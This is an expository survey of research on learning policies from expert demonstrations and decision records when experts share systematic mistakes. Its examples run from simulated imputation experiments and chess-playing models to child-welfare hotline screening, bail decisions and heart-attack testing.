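*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) lets the algorithm choose the situations in which the expert gives demonstrations. The algorithm starts with a probability for each possible reward and requests demonstrations where they should reveal most about its own policy's mistakes. The aim is a policy that, with high probability, is within ε of the best possible one. This is a higher standard than Syed and Schapire's, which compares the policy with the expert. The policy can do better than the expert because it needn't repeat the expert's slips.

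The guarantee assumes a noisily rational expert with a known β, who is always more likely to choose the better action. A consistent mistake breaks this assumption, and the analyst's confidence does not reveal the error. Suppose the analyst is initially 99% sure that the newer drug is better by 1 for patients with the kidney condition, and assigns the remaining 1% to the older drug being better by 1. With β = 2, each time a doctor mistakenly chooses the older drug, the odds in favour of the newer one fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After three demonstrations the analyst is 80% sure that the older drug is better, and after five, more than 99% sure.

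*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models each demonstrator as having a personal bias in the reward they pursue, as well as noise in their behaviour. It criticises an earlier method for treating poor demonstrators as merely noisy versions of experts, and its own model doesn't require the analyst to know in advance who is skilled. Differences between demonstrators can reveal their biases, but a bias they all share can't be separated from the true reward without a further assumption. If each demonstrator acts on the true reward plus a personal bias, adding any amount to the true reward and subtracting it from every bias leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

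## Controlled experiments with known errors and known answers

The proofs take the experts' rate of shared mistakes as given. Experimenters can plant mistakes in artificial records, or give people tasks with known answers, and then count how many of the mistakes a learned policy repeats.

### Mistakes planted in a simulation

Gao and colleagues tested their imputed estimator on artificial cases, each described by two random numbers, x₀ and x₁, that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Action 1 is right when the two numbers have the same sign; otherwise, action 0 is right.

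The simulated experts mostly look at x₀ alone and choose action 1 more often when it is large. They are right only half the time, because the correct action depends just as much on x₁. But they always choose the right action on the cases with the highest x₀, which form the agreement region. This region makes up 20% of all cases in most runs. Most runs used 500 training cases, and Gao and colleagues scored every system on 10,000 new ones.

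The paper gives the rewards as +0.5 for a right action and −0.5 for a wrong one, but its results don't fit those numbers. The experts would score 1,000 points on the 2,000 cases in the agreement region and break even on the other 8,000, for an expected total of 1,000, but the printed total is −994. With −1 for a wrong action, the expected total is −1,000, and the other printed totals for the experts also fit, so the figures below assume −1. Plain weighting then matches imputation if the analyst first adds 1 to every reward, instead of the 0.5 that the stated rewards imply.

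When the experts' consistent choices were all correct, enlarging the agreement region from 10% to 50% of cases raised the experts' own total from −1,774 to 1,239. With imputation, the total for the joint system, which trains an algorithm and a router together, rose from 424 to 2,417, with standard errors of 342 and 399. Without imputation, it fell from 1 to −1,008, much worse than sending every case to the experts. Departing from the experts' choice in the agreement region actually loses 1.5 points, but plain weighting counts the loss as only 0.5, so training rewards the router too little for sending those cases to the experts, who never get them wrong.

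The joint system scored higher with imputation than without it, and more training data did not close the gap. The difference was 1,981 points with 300 training cases, 1,591 with 500, 2,141 with 1,000 and 1,740 with 2,000.

Gao and colleagues then made the experts choose wrongly on a share of the agreement region, which again held 20% of all cases. The table gives total rewards, out of a maximum of 5,000, with standard errors.

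| Share of wrong choices | Experts alone | Algorithm alone, imputed | Joint system, plain | Joint system, imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −994 ± 25 | −661 ± 28 | 131 ± 402 | 1,722 ± 128 |
| 0.1 | −1,290 ± 23 | −653 ± 29 | −200 ± 296 | 1,469 ± 219 |
| 0.2 | −1,589 ± 20 | −652 ± 29 | −162 ± 320 | 1,422 ± 219 |
| 0.3 | −1,891 ± 17 | −679 ± 30 | −185 ± 302 | 1,435 ± 251 |
| 0.4 | −2,209 ± 21 | −675 ± 31 | −188 ± 300 | 969 ± 349 |
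| 0.5 | −2,509 ± 21 | −680 ± 32 | −206 ± 289 | 608 ± 345 |

As the planted error rises from 0 to 0.5, the experts' accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, and the accuracy of the joint system with imputation falls from 78% to 71%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the system is fairly robust to shared mistakes.

The standard errors are large. If they averaged ten runs, as in some of their other experiments, a standard error of 345 means that single runs typically differed from the average by about 1,100 points. They report that imputation improves the joint system significantly at every level of planted error. At 0.5, though, the difference in the printed figures is 814 with a standard error of 450. That is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual two-sided threshold for significance.

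### Why the algorithm didn't inherit the planted mistakes

The algorithm alone scores about the same in every row, so it seems to have inherited none of the planted error. The design explains this. The paper describes the mistakes only as a "uniform bias fraction", which suggests they fall at random within the agreement region. Under imputation, records with the low reward have no effect on training. The remaining records all favour the right action, and the mistaken cases are scattered among them. Even when half the choices are wrong, the algorithm trains only on correct examples, though on fewer of them.

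Random mistakes also restore overlap, as the doctors' slips did in the earlier example. This doesn't apply to the 40 patients with the kidney condition, because every doctor treated them wrongly.

Another reason for the algorithm's poor score is that it did no better than a rule that separates the two actions with one straight line, although the paper describes the algorithm as a three-layer neural network. Such a rule can be right on at most about 62.5% of these cases, which would earn −625. The trained algorithm was right on about 62%, so better records could hardly have improved its score.

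The same limit may explain why the joint system does better and why the planted mistakes hurt it. Suppose the router sends every case with a positive x₀ to the experts and leaves the rest to the algorithm. A straight line is enough for the algorithm's half, so it makes no mistakes there. If the experts' consistent choices are all correct, the team is right on 85% of all cases and earns 2,750. If half of those choices are wrong, it earns 1,250. The whole loss of 1,500 comes from experts repeating their mistakes on the cases they receive.

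These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the theorem, which bounds the error in a policy's estimated value. With half the consistent choices wrong, the experts' regret is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15 per case, or 1,500 points in total. For an algorithm that always acted correctly in the agreement region, the estimated value would be too low by exactly that amount. Gao and colleagues could have checked this, since they knew every outcome, but the tables contain only true rewards. No prediction about the joint system's fall of 1,114 points follows from the theorem. The fall is smaller than 1,500, but its standard error is about 370.

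The simulation also guarantees that exactly one action works on each case, so it can't show what happens when both actions work. A more informative test would make the experts wrong on every case in one corner of the agreement region, then compare the estimated and true values of policies that do and don't correct the mistake.

### Agreement among human annotators

Gao and colleagues used two sets of labels from real people. In the first, about ten annotators per post judged whether 1,471 Twitter posts contained hate speech or offensive language. In the second, CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. Gao and colleagues grouped the items by how often people gave the more common answer and compared the human decisions with reference labels.

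On the posts, near-unanimous decisions earned an average reward of 0.478 out of 0.5, compared with 0.038 where annotators were almost evenly split. On the photographs, near-unanimous decisions earned 0.9995 out of 1. The table converts these rewards into error rates. A wrong answer appears to score −0.5 for posts and −1 for photographs. If it scored 0 for photographs, the error rates for photographs would double.

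| Propensity of the more common answer | Posts | Error rate | Photographs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 99% | 463 | 2.2% | 4,308 | 0.02% |
| 90–99% | 56 | 8.9% | 4,413 | 3.6% |
| 80–90% | 350 | 18.3% | 589 | 14.8% |
| 70–80% | 215 | 32.6% | 258 | 25.7% |
| 60–70% | 200 | 41.5% | 149 | 38.0% |
| 50–60% | 132 | 46.2% | not given | not given |

Much of this pattern is arithmetic. Gao and colleagues draw one annotator at random to supply the human decision for a post. If annotators split 55 to 45, at least 45% of their answers are wrong, whichever side is right. More generally, if a share p gives the more common answer and that answer is right with probability m, the expected error rate is

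$$m(1-p)+(1-m)\,p.$$

Solving this for m, we find that with ten annotators per post, the more common answer matched the reference label on roughly 90% of posts where nine agreed, 79% where eight agreed, 71% where seven agreed, and 98% of the near-unanimous posts. Agreement is therefore informative about the posts, though less so than the raw error rates suggest. On the photographs, the error rates at every level of agreement below near-unanimity are about what we would expect if the more common answer were always right, so the majority was usually correct even when annotators were divided.

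The near-unanimous errors are ten posts and about one photograph. Ten out of 463 is a small count, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1% to 4%. If the reference labels are right, these ten posts form the error region and make up 0.7% of all posts, far below the error rates of 10% to 50% that Gao and colleagues planted in their simulated agreement region.

But people also produced the reference labels, so the table measures how often two groups of people disagree and doesn't count mistakes they share. Suppose both groups misread the same slang term in another 23 of the near-unanimous posts. The annotators' true error rate on the near-unanimous posts would be about 7%, but the table would still give 2.2%, because their answers would match the labels. The ten apparent errors might equally be mistakes in the reference labels.

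Gao and colleagues have doubts about the hate-speech labels because the coders agreed unanimously on only 26% of the posts they labelled as hate speech. The researchers therefore added the photographs, whose labels they consider more reliable. Better labels reduce the risk of a shared mistake, and photographs of animals and vehicles probably leave less room for one than judgements about offensive language.

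### Imputation and routing with human data

Imputation helped on both sets. With half of the posts used for training, it raised the algorithm's total on the rest from 92 to 152. With 70% of the photographs used for training, it raised the algorithm's accuracy from about 96.3% to 96.8%. Such gains are expected when consistent decisions nearly always match the labels, because the imputed reward is then nearly always right.

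Adding human help made less difference. When both used imputation, the joint system scored slightly lower than the algorithm alone on the posts at all three training sizes, for example 146 against 152, though the standard errors are about 13. On the photographs it scored slightly higher, 2,819 against 2,808 out of 3,000.

The paper reports a score of 36 for the human annotators on the posts, with a standard error of 44, which is hard to reconcile with its own agreement table. Given the rewards in that table, a randomly chosen annotator should score about 210 on half of the posts, more than any of the learned systems. The claim that the learned systems beat the annotators on this task therefore needs checking.

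Routing can also exploit differences between individuals. In another experiment, five people had annotated sentences from biomedical papers, with accuracies from 64% to 93%. When consulting people had no penalty, a router that chose randomly among them scored 250 on 300 test sentences. A router that was told who had made each past decision scored 270, or 90%, and in this dataset it sent nothing to the weakest annotator. The best annotator alone should have scored about 279. Such a router can learn to avoid one person's mistakes, but if all five misjudge a sentence, sending it to any of them gives a wrong answer.

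Gao and colleagues also built a detector that sends unfamiliar cases to humans. They trained an algorithm on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The algorithm alone scored 6,083, while simulated humans scored 43,066. With the detector, the system matched the humans by sending them every case. The detector would not flag the 40 patients with the kidney condition, because the files contain many patients just like them.

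### What a majority vote can correct

A vote removes mistakes that people make independently. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time, and whether one of them errs has no bearing on whether the others do. Three annotators reach a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are, so the probability is

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784.$$

With more annotators, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches 100%. Now suppose each annotator is still right 70% of the time, but they all make the same mistake on 10% of cases. On the remaining 90%, they err independently and each is right about 78% of the time.

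| Number of voters | Vote correct, all errors independent | Vote correct, 10% of cases misjudged by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 88% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 90% |

The two groups are indistinguishable with one voter and almost the same with three. As the number of voters grows, the first group approaches 100%, while the second cannot exceed 90%.

Voting increases error when a mistake is common but not universal. If each annotator has a 40% chance of being right on some kind of case, a majority vote of 11 annotators is right about 25% of the time, and a vote of 51 about 7%. A policy that copies the most common choice makes the mistake every time, although a policy that learns from outcomes could still correct it.

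The same reasoning applies to the ten near-unanimous posts. About 22% of individual answers in the dataset were wrong. If ten annotators erred independently at that rate, all ten would be wrong on about one post in four million. Ten such posts among 463 must come from something the annotators had in common, or from errors in the labels.

### Models that outplay the players they copy

A model trained on many people's behaviour can take such a vote implicitly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model's training data contained only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and did not include the ratings.

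The result depends on the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. At temperature 1, the model chooses each move as often as it predicts the players would. Close to 0, it nearly always plays the most probable move. If 40% of players find the good move in some position and 20% choose each of three blunders, the model plays the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and nearly always at a temperature close to 0.

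Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a learned policy can outperform the best expert only if the temperature is lowered. A perfect copy at temperature 1 earns the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward. They also prove that a low enough temperature is sufficient when a single expert follows the best policy apart from random errors, or when several experts are each right in a different area and choose at random elsewhere. In both cases, they assume that the wrong choices are spread evenly over the available actions.

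The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the probability of winning, as estimated by a strong chess program, by an average of only about two percentage points per move. The gain was above five points in some positions, which fits the idea that weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders that other weak players wouldn't make.

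The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data were less diverse, and they found that players' choices varied less as the cap rose, at least in positions common enough to measure. The errors that stronger players still make may also be ones they share. A simpler explanation, which the experiment doesn't exclude, is that the models were small and played without seeing the board, so a rating of about 1500 may have been close to the best they could do with any data.

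No one knows the best move in every chess position, so it is hard to tell whether a model has repeated a shared mistake. To avoid this problem in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about this fictional world. Each expert believed some true facts and some false ones, in which another name of the same type replaced the correct one. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and tested it on the true facts.

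When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts still answered over 80% of queries correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. About 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to a query and the other 80 give many different wrong names, so the right answer is the most common one even without a majority. If 30 of those 80 had shared one wrong name, the model would have learned that name instead.

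Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people's misconceptions are often shared, and they look for another route to the right answer. Experts may write more about subjects they know. For two experts a and b, they prove that a model sampling from the mixture of their writings can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0,$$

where r is an expert's average reward on a question and g is the share of the writing on it that comes from that expert. In words, the better expert on a subject must tend to be the one who writes more about it. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 10% on the other's, and the two subjects come up equally often. Each is right on half of all questions. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

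In the matching experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. The main text doesn't specify whether experts who were wrong about a fact gave the same wrong answer, so it is unclear how severely the experiment tested shared misconceptions. The theorem does show that this route can't help on a question both experts get wrong, because their rewards are equal and the term is zero, however much either writes. Doctors on a ward can't choose to treat only the patients they understand, so their records may lack the signal that helped the model.

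Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For instance, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. The experts in this test lacked some facts but wrote nothing false, so the model had no shared mistake to overcome.

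### A single weaker teacher

Zhang and colleagues relate their work to *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a term that Burns and colleagues used in a 2023 paper on training strong language models with labels from weaker ones. With only one teacher, a vote can't average out errors across people. If the teacher also always gives the same answer to the same question, it repeats its mistakes each time.

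A student can do better than its teacher only by departing from the teacher's labels where they are wrong. Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of questions, with no pattern the student can detect. A student that learns the general pattern will get most of those questions right, much as the algorithm in Gao and colleagues' simulation learned from correct examples nearby. If the 10% are instead all the questions containing a double negative, the student can learn the mistake as a rule. A more capable student may learn it faster, because it recognises double negatives more reliably. Experimenters can't tell from an average accuracy above the teacher's which kinds of mistake the student has corrected, so they need to score scattered and systematic mistakes separately.

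The noisy teachers that Sriraman and colleagues used in 2026 made scattered mistakes. In their school mathematics test, they added noise by raising the teacher's sampling temperature from 1 to 4, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues did with chess. This adds random errors but doesn't change which answers the teacher prefers, so we can't infer from the student's success how it would do with a teacher that confidently prefers a wrong method.

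### Steady demonstrators and good ones

People who teach robots by demonstration press wrong buttons, overshoot and take detours. Some learning methods try to separate good demonstrations from bad ones without asking anyone to grade them. Sagheb and Losey describe two earlier methods in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. The first treats demonstrations as high-quality when people act consistently in a given situation, and as low-quality when their actions vary widely. The second makes the robot concentrate on the most common behaviour, but they point out that it falls short when most of the data doesn't come from experts.

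Both methods reward steadiness, which makes behaviour easy to copy but is a poor measure of its quality. Suppose two people show a robot where to hit a puck. One always hits it 2 cm left of the correct spot. The other's hits are centred on the correct spot, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The steady person's average squared miss is 4 cm² and the other's is 9 cm², so a single attempt by the steady person is more accurate on average.

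| Demonstrations averaged | Typical miss, copying the steady person | Typical miss, copying the shaky person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm | 3 cm |
| 3 | 2 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 100 | 2 cm | 0.3 cm |

After three demonstrations, a policy already learns better from the worse player than from the steady one. A method that scores demonstrations by consistency would choose the steady player in every row of the table.

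Sagheb and Losey model each demonstrated action as the action the person intended plus an error. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the robot replace any demonstrated action with one within a radius Δ of it, and looks for the most definite policy these replacements allow. A larger radius produces simpler policies that may stray further from what people did. Sagheb and Losey recommend a small radius for expert teachers and a large one for beginners. They report that robots trained this way generally performed better than robots trained with existing methods that also learn only from recorded demonstrations, both in simulations with several types of noise and in tests with 20 human demonstrators, which included a game of air hockey.

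The method uses the same information as a vote, but also assumes that the intended behaviour is simple. This helps when mistakes make behaviour look more complicated than the intention behind it. For example, if people usually hit the puck but occasionally miss, "always hit the puck" is both simpler and better than what they do. But if everyone hits it 2 cm to the left, the simplest policy that fits does too.

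A learner's preference for simple policies can also preserve a mistake. The right policy for the 400 patients makes an exception for the 40 with the kidney condition. The doctors' policy is simpler because it leaves out that exception, so a learner with this preference would keep it. If a few doctors had begun to make the exception, the learner might treat their correct decisions as noise.

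## Records of hotline screeners, judges and doctors

Records from hotlines, courts and hospitals don't show which decisions were mistakes, unlike experiments in which researchers plant the mistakes themselves. The records also often have *selective labels*, meaning that the outcome of interest is visible after one decision but not after the other. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, and a hospital learns what a heart test would find only if a doctor orders it.

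When outcomes are missing, some researchers trust experts' decisions wherever the experts agree. Others use differences between experts to estimate the missing outcomes, and have found that experienced judges and doctors make systematic mistakes.

### One screener per call

When someone reports possible child maltreatment to a hotline, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies 46,544 reports made in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. The county later gave its screeners a statistical model that predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home.

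Screeners rightly consider more than placement. A child may be in danger when the call comes in and still stay at home because the family accepts help. The call then gets a low-risk label, although the screener was right to send someone. In the paper's later journal version, De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term *construct gap* for the difference between what a decision is about and what its label measures. They propose training a model on the screeners' decisions where screeners agree and on recorded outcomes everywhere else.

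Only one screener handles each call, so an analyst can't count votes as with the annotated posts and photographs. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the screener's decision and estimate how much each screener's past decisions contribute to a given prediction. They use *influence functions*, which approximate the effect of removing records without retraining the model. Write p(x) for the predicted probability that a screener sends an investigator, $\ell_i$ for the model's loss on record i, $\hat\theta$ for its fitted parameters and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Removing all the records of screener e changes the prediction by approximately

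$$\nabla p(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\sum_{i\in e}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The sum measures how strongly that screener's records pull on the parameters, H⁻¹ converts the pull into a change in the parameters, and ∇p(x) converts that change into a change in the prediction.

A very simple model shows what the analyst looks for. It starts with two imaginary decisions, one to investigate and one not to, and adds 100 real decisions on calls of the same kind. Its prediction is the share of all 102 decisions that were to investigate. With this model, we can remove each screener's records and recalculate the prediction exactly.

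| Who handled the 100 calls | Prediction | Change if we remove one screener |
|---|---|---|
| Five screeners, 20 calls each, all investigated | 0.99 | −0.002, whoever it is |
| One screener, all investigated | 0.99 | −0.49 |
| Five screeners, 20 calls each, one of whom never investigates | 0.79 | −0.05 for each of the four, +0.19 for the fifth |

The first two rows have the same prediction, but in the second it reflects one person's habit, as might happen if a single screener takes all the night calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a case as agreement only if the prediction is confident, several screeners contribute to it, and their influence mostly moves it in the same direction.

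This is an estimate of what other screeners would have done, based on calls that the model treats as similar. If screeners decide differently because of a detail missing from the files, the model may treat two kinds of call as one.

### Putting decisions in place of outcomes

The next step is to merge the labels. With D for the screener's decision, Y for the recorded outcome and S for the estimated agreement region, the new label is

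$$Y^{A}=\begin{cases}D & \text{if } x\in S,\\ Y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The analyst trains the final model on these labels. Whether they are better than the recorded outcomes depends on which label is more often right in the agreement region. If T stands for whether a call really warranted an investigation, merging changes the share of correct labels by

$$\Pr(x\in S)\,\big[\Pr(D=T\mid x\in S)-\Pr(Y=T\mid x\in S)\big].$$

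In a hypothetical set of 200 calls that every screener would investigate, 60 led to a placement, and we assume all 60 warranted investigation. The table gives the number of correct labels for three possible totals of calls that warranted investigation.

| Calls that warranted an investigation | Correct labels from placements | Correct labels from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 110 | 150 |
| 130 | 130 | 130 |
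| 90 | 170 | 90 |

Merging improves the labels if more than 130 of the 200 calls warranted an investigation. The records are identical in all three rows, so the analyst needs information from outside them to judge how far to trust the screeners.

More accurate labels may not produce a better model, because a mistake that all the screeners share harms training more than scattered errors in the placement labels do.

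Calls that every screener turns away get the merged label "no investigation needed". The record may contain little evidence against that label, because the family is investigated, and a child possibly placed, only if somebody calls again. Merging therefore makes much the same assumption as Gao and colleagues' imputation, that the option nobody chose would have been worse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the merged-label model with models trained on outcomes alone or decisions alone. They found high-risk calls whose risk the screeners considered but the placement label only partly captured. On these calls, merging the labels significantly improved *precision*, the share of flagged calls that belong in the category. They plot the precision results for the hotline data without giving figures, so it is hard to say how much a county would gain.

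De-Arteaga and colleagues published a revised version in *Management Science* in 2025. They added simulations in a clinical setting and concluded that the approach predicts better than learning from outcomes or decisions alone. The hotline results are good evidence that screeners know something the placement label doesn't capture, but they don't measure how often screeners are wrong when they all agree.

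### When the screeners share a bias

De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a bias. They also simulated this case, and their method failed, as one would expect when the merged labels repeat the bias.

One proposed diagnostic is *demographic parity*, which requires that different groups receive a decision at the same rate. Suppose that, within the agreement region, screeners investigate 30% of calls about Black children and 20% of calls about white children. The analyst would look for the cause of this ten-percentage-point gap before using those decisions as labels.

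A difference in investigation rates between groups doesn't prove bias, since the calls themselves may differ. Equal rates don't rule out bias either, because screeners could investigate 20% of calls in both groups but choose mostly the wrong families in one of them. Comparing rates also misses mistakes unrelated to group membership. If every screener underrates a certain kind of injury and children in all groups suffer it equally often, the rates stay equal. To detect the doctors' mistake with the 40 kidney patients, an analyst would have to compare the treatment of patients with and without the condition and know that the difference was unjustified.

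Discrimination may account for only part of a difference in release rates. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes to racial discrimination about two-thirds of the difference in average release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City. This includes both racial bias and *statistical discrimination*, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk. If the difference were six percentage points, a parity check would report all six, while the paper's estimate would attribute about four to discrimination. To separate discrimination from the rest of the difference, the researchers needed to know the average risk of each group, including the defendants whom judges had detained.

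### Borrowing outcomes from a more lenient judge

Judges in New York City decide whether to detain or release defendants before trial. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) write that this decision rests on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, and that such predictions are hard even for experienced judges.

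The city assigns judges to cases almost at random, so differences between judges' results come mostly from the judges rather than the defendants. Some judges release more people than others, so the lenient judges' records contain outcomes for the sort of defendant a strict judge would have detained.

In this example, a lenient judge and a strict one each see 1,000 defendants. An algorithm then ranks the defendants the lenient judge released and detains the 100 with the highest predicted risk.

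| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 76 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm | 800 | 55 |

The same number of people are detained in the last two rows, but the algorithm's choices prevent 21 more missed appearances. The calculation uses only recorded outcomes, because the algorithm only detains people whom the lenient judge released. The result therefore measures the judge and the algorithm together, since the algorithm cannot release any of the 100 people the judge detained.

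Economists who applied this idea to New York City's bail records found that judges released many defendants whom an algorithm could identify as high-risk. They also simulated replacing the judges' ranking of defendants with the algorithm's. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could fall by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures depend on outcomes for detained defendants, which the simulation estimated from released defendants with similar files. If judges detained people for good reasons missing from the files, the estimated outcomes would be too favourable.

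The other main objection is that judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts. A judge who gives extra weight to violent crime or racial inequity may reasonably release a person with a high risk of missing court and detain one with a lower risk. A policy that reduces missed appearances could then be worse by that judge's standards.

### A contradiction in one judge's decisions

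Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any reasonable set of preferences could explain a judge's choices. His test allows that judges may know things the files omit.

A judge who predicts risk accurately, and weighs missed appearances against detention in the same way for everyone in some category, releases people below a certain risk and detains people above it. The average risk among those released must then be at or below the threshold, and the average among those detained at or above it. This has to hold even when we compare different kinds of defendant within the category:

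$$\Pr(\text{miss}\mid\text{released},\,x)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{miss}\mid\text{detained},\,x').$$

The left side is in the records. The right side isn't, but more lenient judges can limit it.

A hypothetical court sees two kinds of defendant, A and B. A strict judge releases most of the A defendants, and 40% of those released miss court. Of every 100 B defendants, this judge releases 50, of whom 4 miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 B defendants, and 9 miss court. Nobody knows what the remaining 10 would have done, so between 9 and 19 of every 100 would miss court if all 100 were released. Four of these are among the 50 the strict judge released, so between 5 and 15 are among the 50 that judge detained, a rate between 10% and 30%.

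Even at the top of this range, the strict judge detained people with an average risk of 30% while releasing others with an average risk of 40%. If the judge cares equally about missed appearances by A and B defendants, the judge must have misjudged the risk, because no threshold is both above 40% and below 30%.

Much of the argument depends on that condition. If A defendants are parents of young children, a judge might knowingly accept more risk to keep them at home. An analyst therefore has to decide which characteristics may affect a judge's preferences and which only help to predict risk. Anyone who disputes that division can also dispute the finding that the judge made a mistake. In an earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2022) explains that mistakes are hard to uncover because researchers know neither the decision-makers' preferences nor their information.

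Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. He also finds that replacing judges with an algorithm on the decisions where these mistakes occur would improve on the status quo.

The 20% figure is a lower limit, because a judge can misjudge risk without producing a contradiction the test can detect. It is a share of judges, so it doesn't measure how often decisions are wrong. It also doesn't show whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each of them misjudges a different kind of defendant, their colleagues will often disagree with them, and the decisions on which all the judges agree could still be mostly right.

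### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation on bail and may override it. This is close to deferral, except that the human decides when to take over. An override could improve the decision if the judge knows something the algorithm doesn't.

When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them made worse decisions than it would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Giving every judge the final word would therefore reduce accuracy overall, but a system that could identify the better judges could gain from their overrides.

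This finding complicates the use of agreement, because if most judges override the algorithm for the same bad reason and a few resist it, a method that follows the majority will treat the better judges as the exceptions. De-Arteaga and colleagues require that the experts' influence on a prediction mostly point the same way, but this would exclude such cases only if the better judges had handled enough of them to affect the prediction.

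### Testing for heart attack

Doctors in emergency departments face a similar problem when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm on patients' records to predict each patient's risk of one and compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested some patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test, but did not test others whose risk was predictably high, some of whom later suffered serious harm or died. A general incentive to test too much could explain the unnecessary tests but not the missed ones. They suggest that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

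Doctors may have had good reasons that the files omit. A patient might be too frail for the treatment that a positive test would lead to, so not testing them would be sensible and their later death wouldn't be evidence of a mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer address this by comparing shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. Patients don't choose their shift, so frail patients should be about as common on each. If doctors were leaving out only patients who couldn't benefit, testing more high-risk patients wouldn't improve their health. The comparison supported the conclusion that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients.

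This answer depends on the shifts being alike in other respects. If a team that tests more also treats patients more attentively, the estimated benefit of testing includes some of the benefit of better care.

### Does agreement signal correctness?

The bail studies seem to conflict with the hotline study because they use recorded outcomes to judge the experts, while De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt the recorded outcomes and use the experts' decisions to correct them.

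The more sensible choice depends on how closely the outcome matches the purpose of the decision. A missed court date is close to what New York City's judges have to predict. Removal from the home is a much less direct measure of whether a call deserved an investigation, and the investigation can affect whether removal happens. The case for trusting outcomes is therefore stronger in the bail records than in the hotline records, though it is weaker if judges also care about things other than missed court dates.

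De-Arteaga and colleagues look for cases in which experts would agree, while Rambachan tests judges one at a time. To find out how often judges are wrong when they all agree, researchers would need outcomes for the people whom every judge detained.

### Defendants whom every judge detains

All the designs that compare judges or shifts use disagreement between decision makers to recover missing outcomes. As in Manski's example of treatments, the possible range for a group's risk is as wide as the share of its outcomes that are missing. Here, that is the share of the group that the most lenient judge detains. If every judge detains every defendant of some kind, the range runs from 0 to 1. The right side of Rambachan's inequality can then be as high as 1, so these detentions can never violate it.

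The comparison between a lenient judge and an algorithm fails for the same reason. It starts with defendants the lenient judge released, so it leaves out any type of defendant that no judge releases.

If every judge releases A defendants, however, the records show how many miss court. The analyst also knows the outcome under detention, because a detained defendant can't fail to appear. A miss rate of 40% among A defendants would still be inconsistent with detaining B defendants whose rate is at most 30%. The bail records can therefore reveal that judges all mistakenly release people who are too risky, but not that they all mistakenly detain people who are safe.

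The hospital records also show unnecessary tests more clearly than needed tests that doctors skipped. If doctors test every patient of a certain kind and never find anything, the records show that the tests were unnecessary. If they test none of these patients, the records may show later heart attacks, but not whether a test would have prevented any.

Arnold and colleagues estimate the average risk of all defendants, including those whom nobody releases, by extrapolating across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Suppose that 14 of every 100 defendants miss court under judges who release 70, 18 under judges who release 80, and 23 under judges who release 90. Continuing the last step in a straight line gives 28 for a judge who releases all 100, and continuing the upward curve, with steps of four, five and then six, gives 29. Without extrapolation, the answer could be anything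 from 23 to 33.

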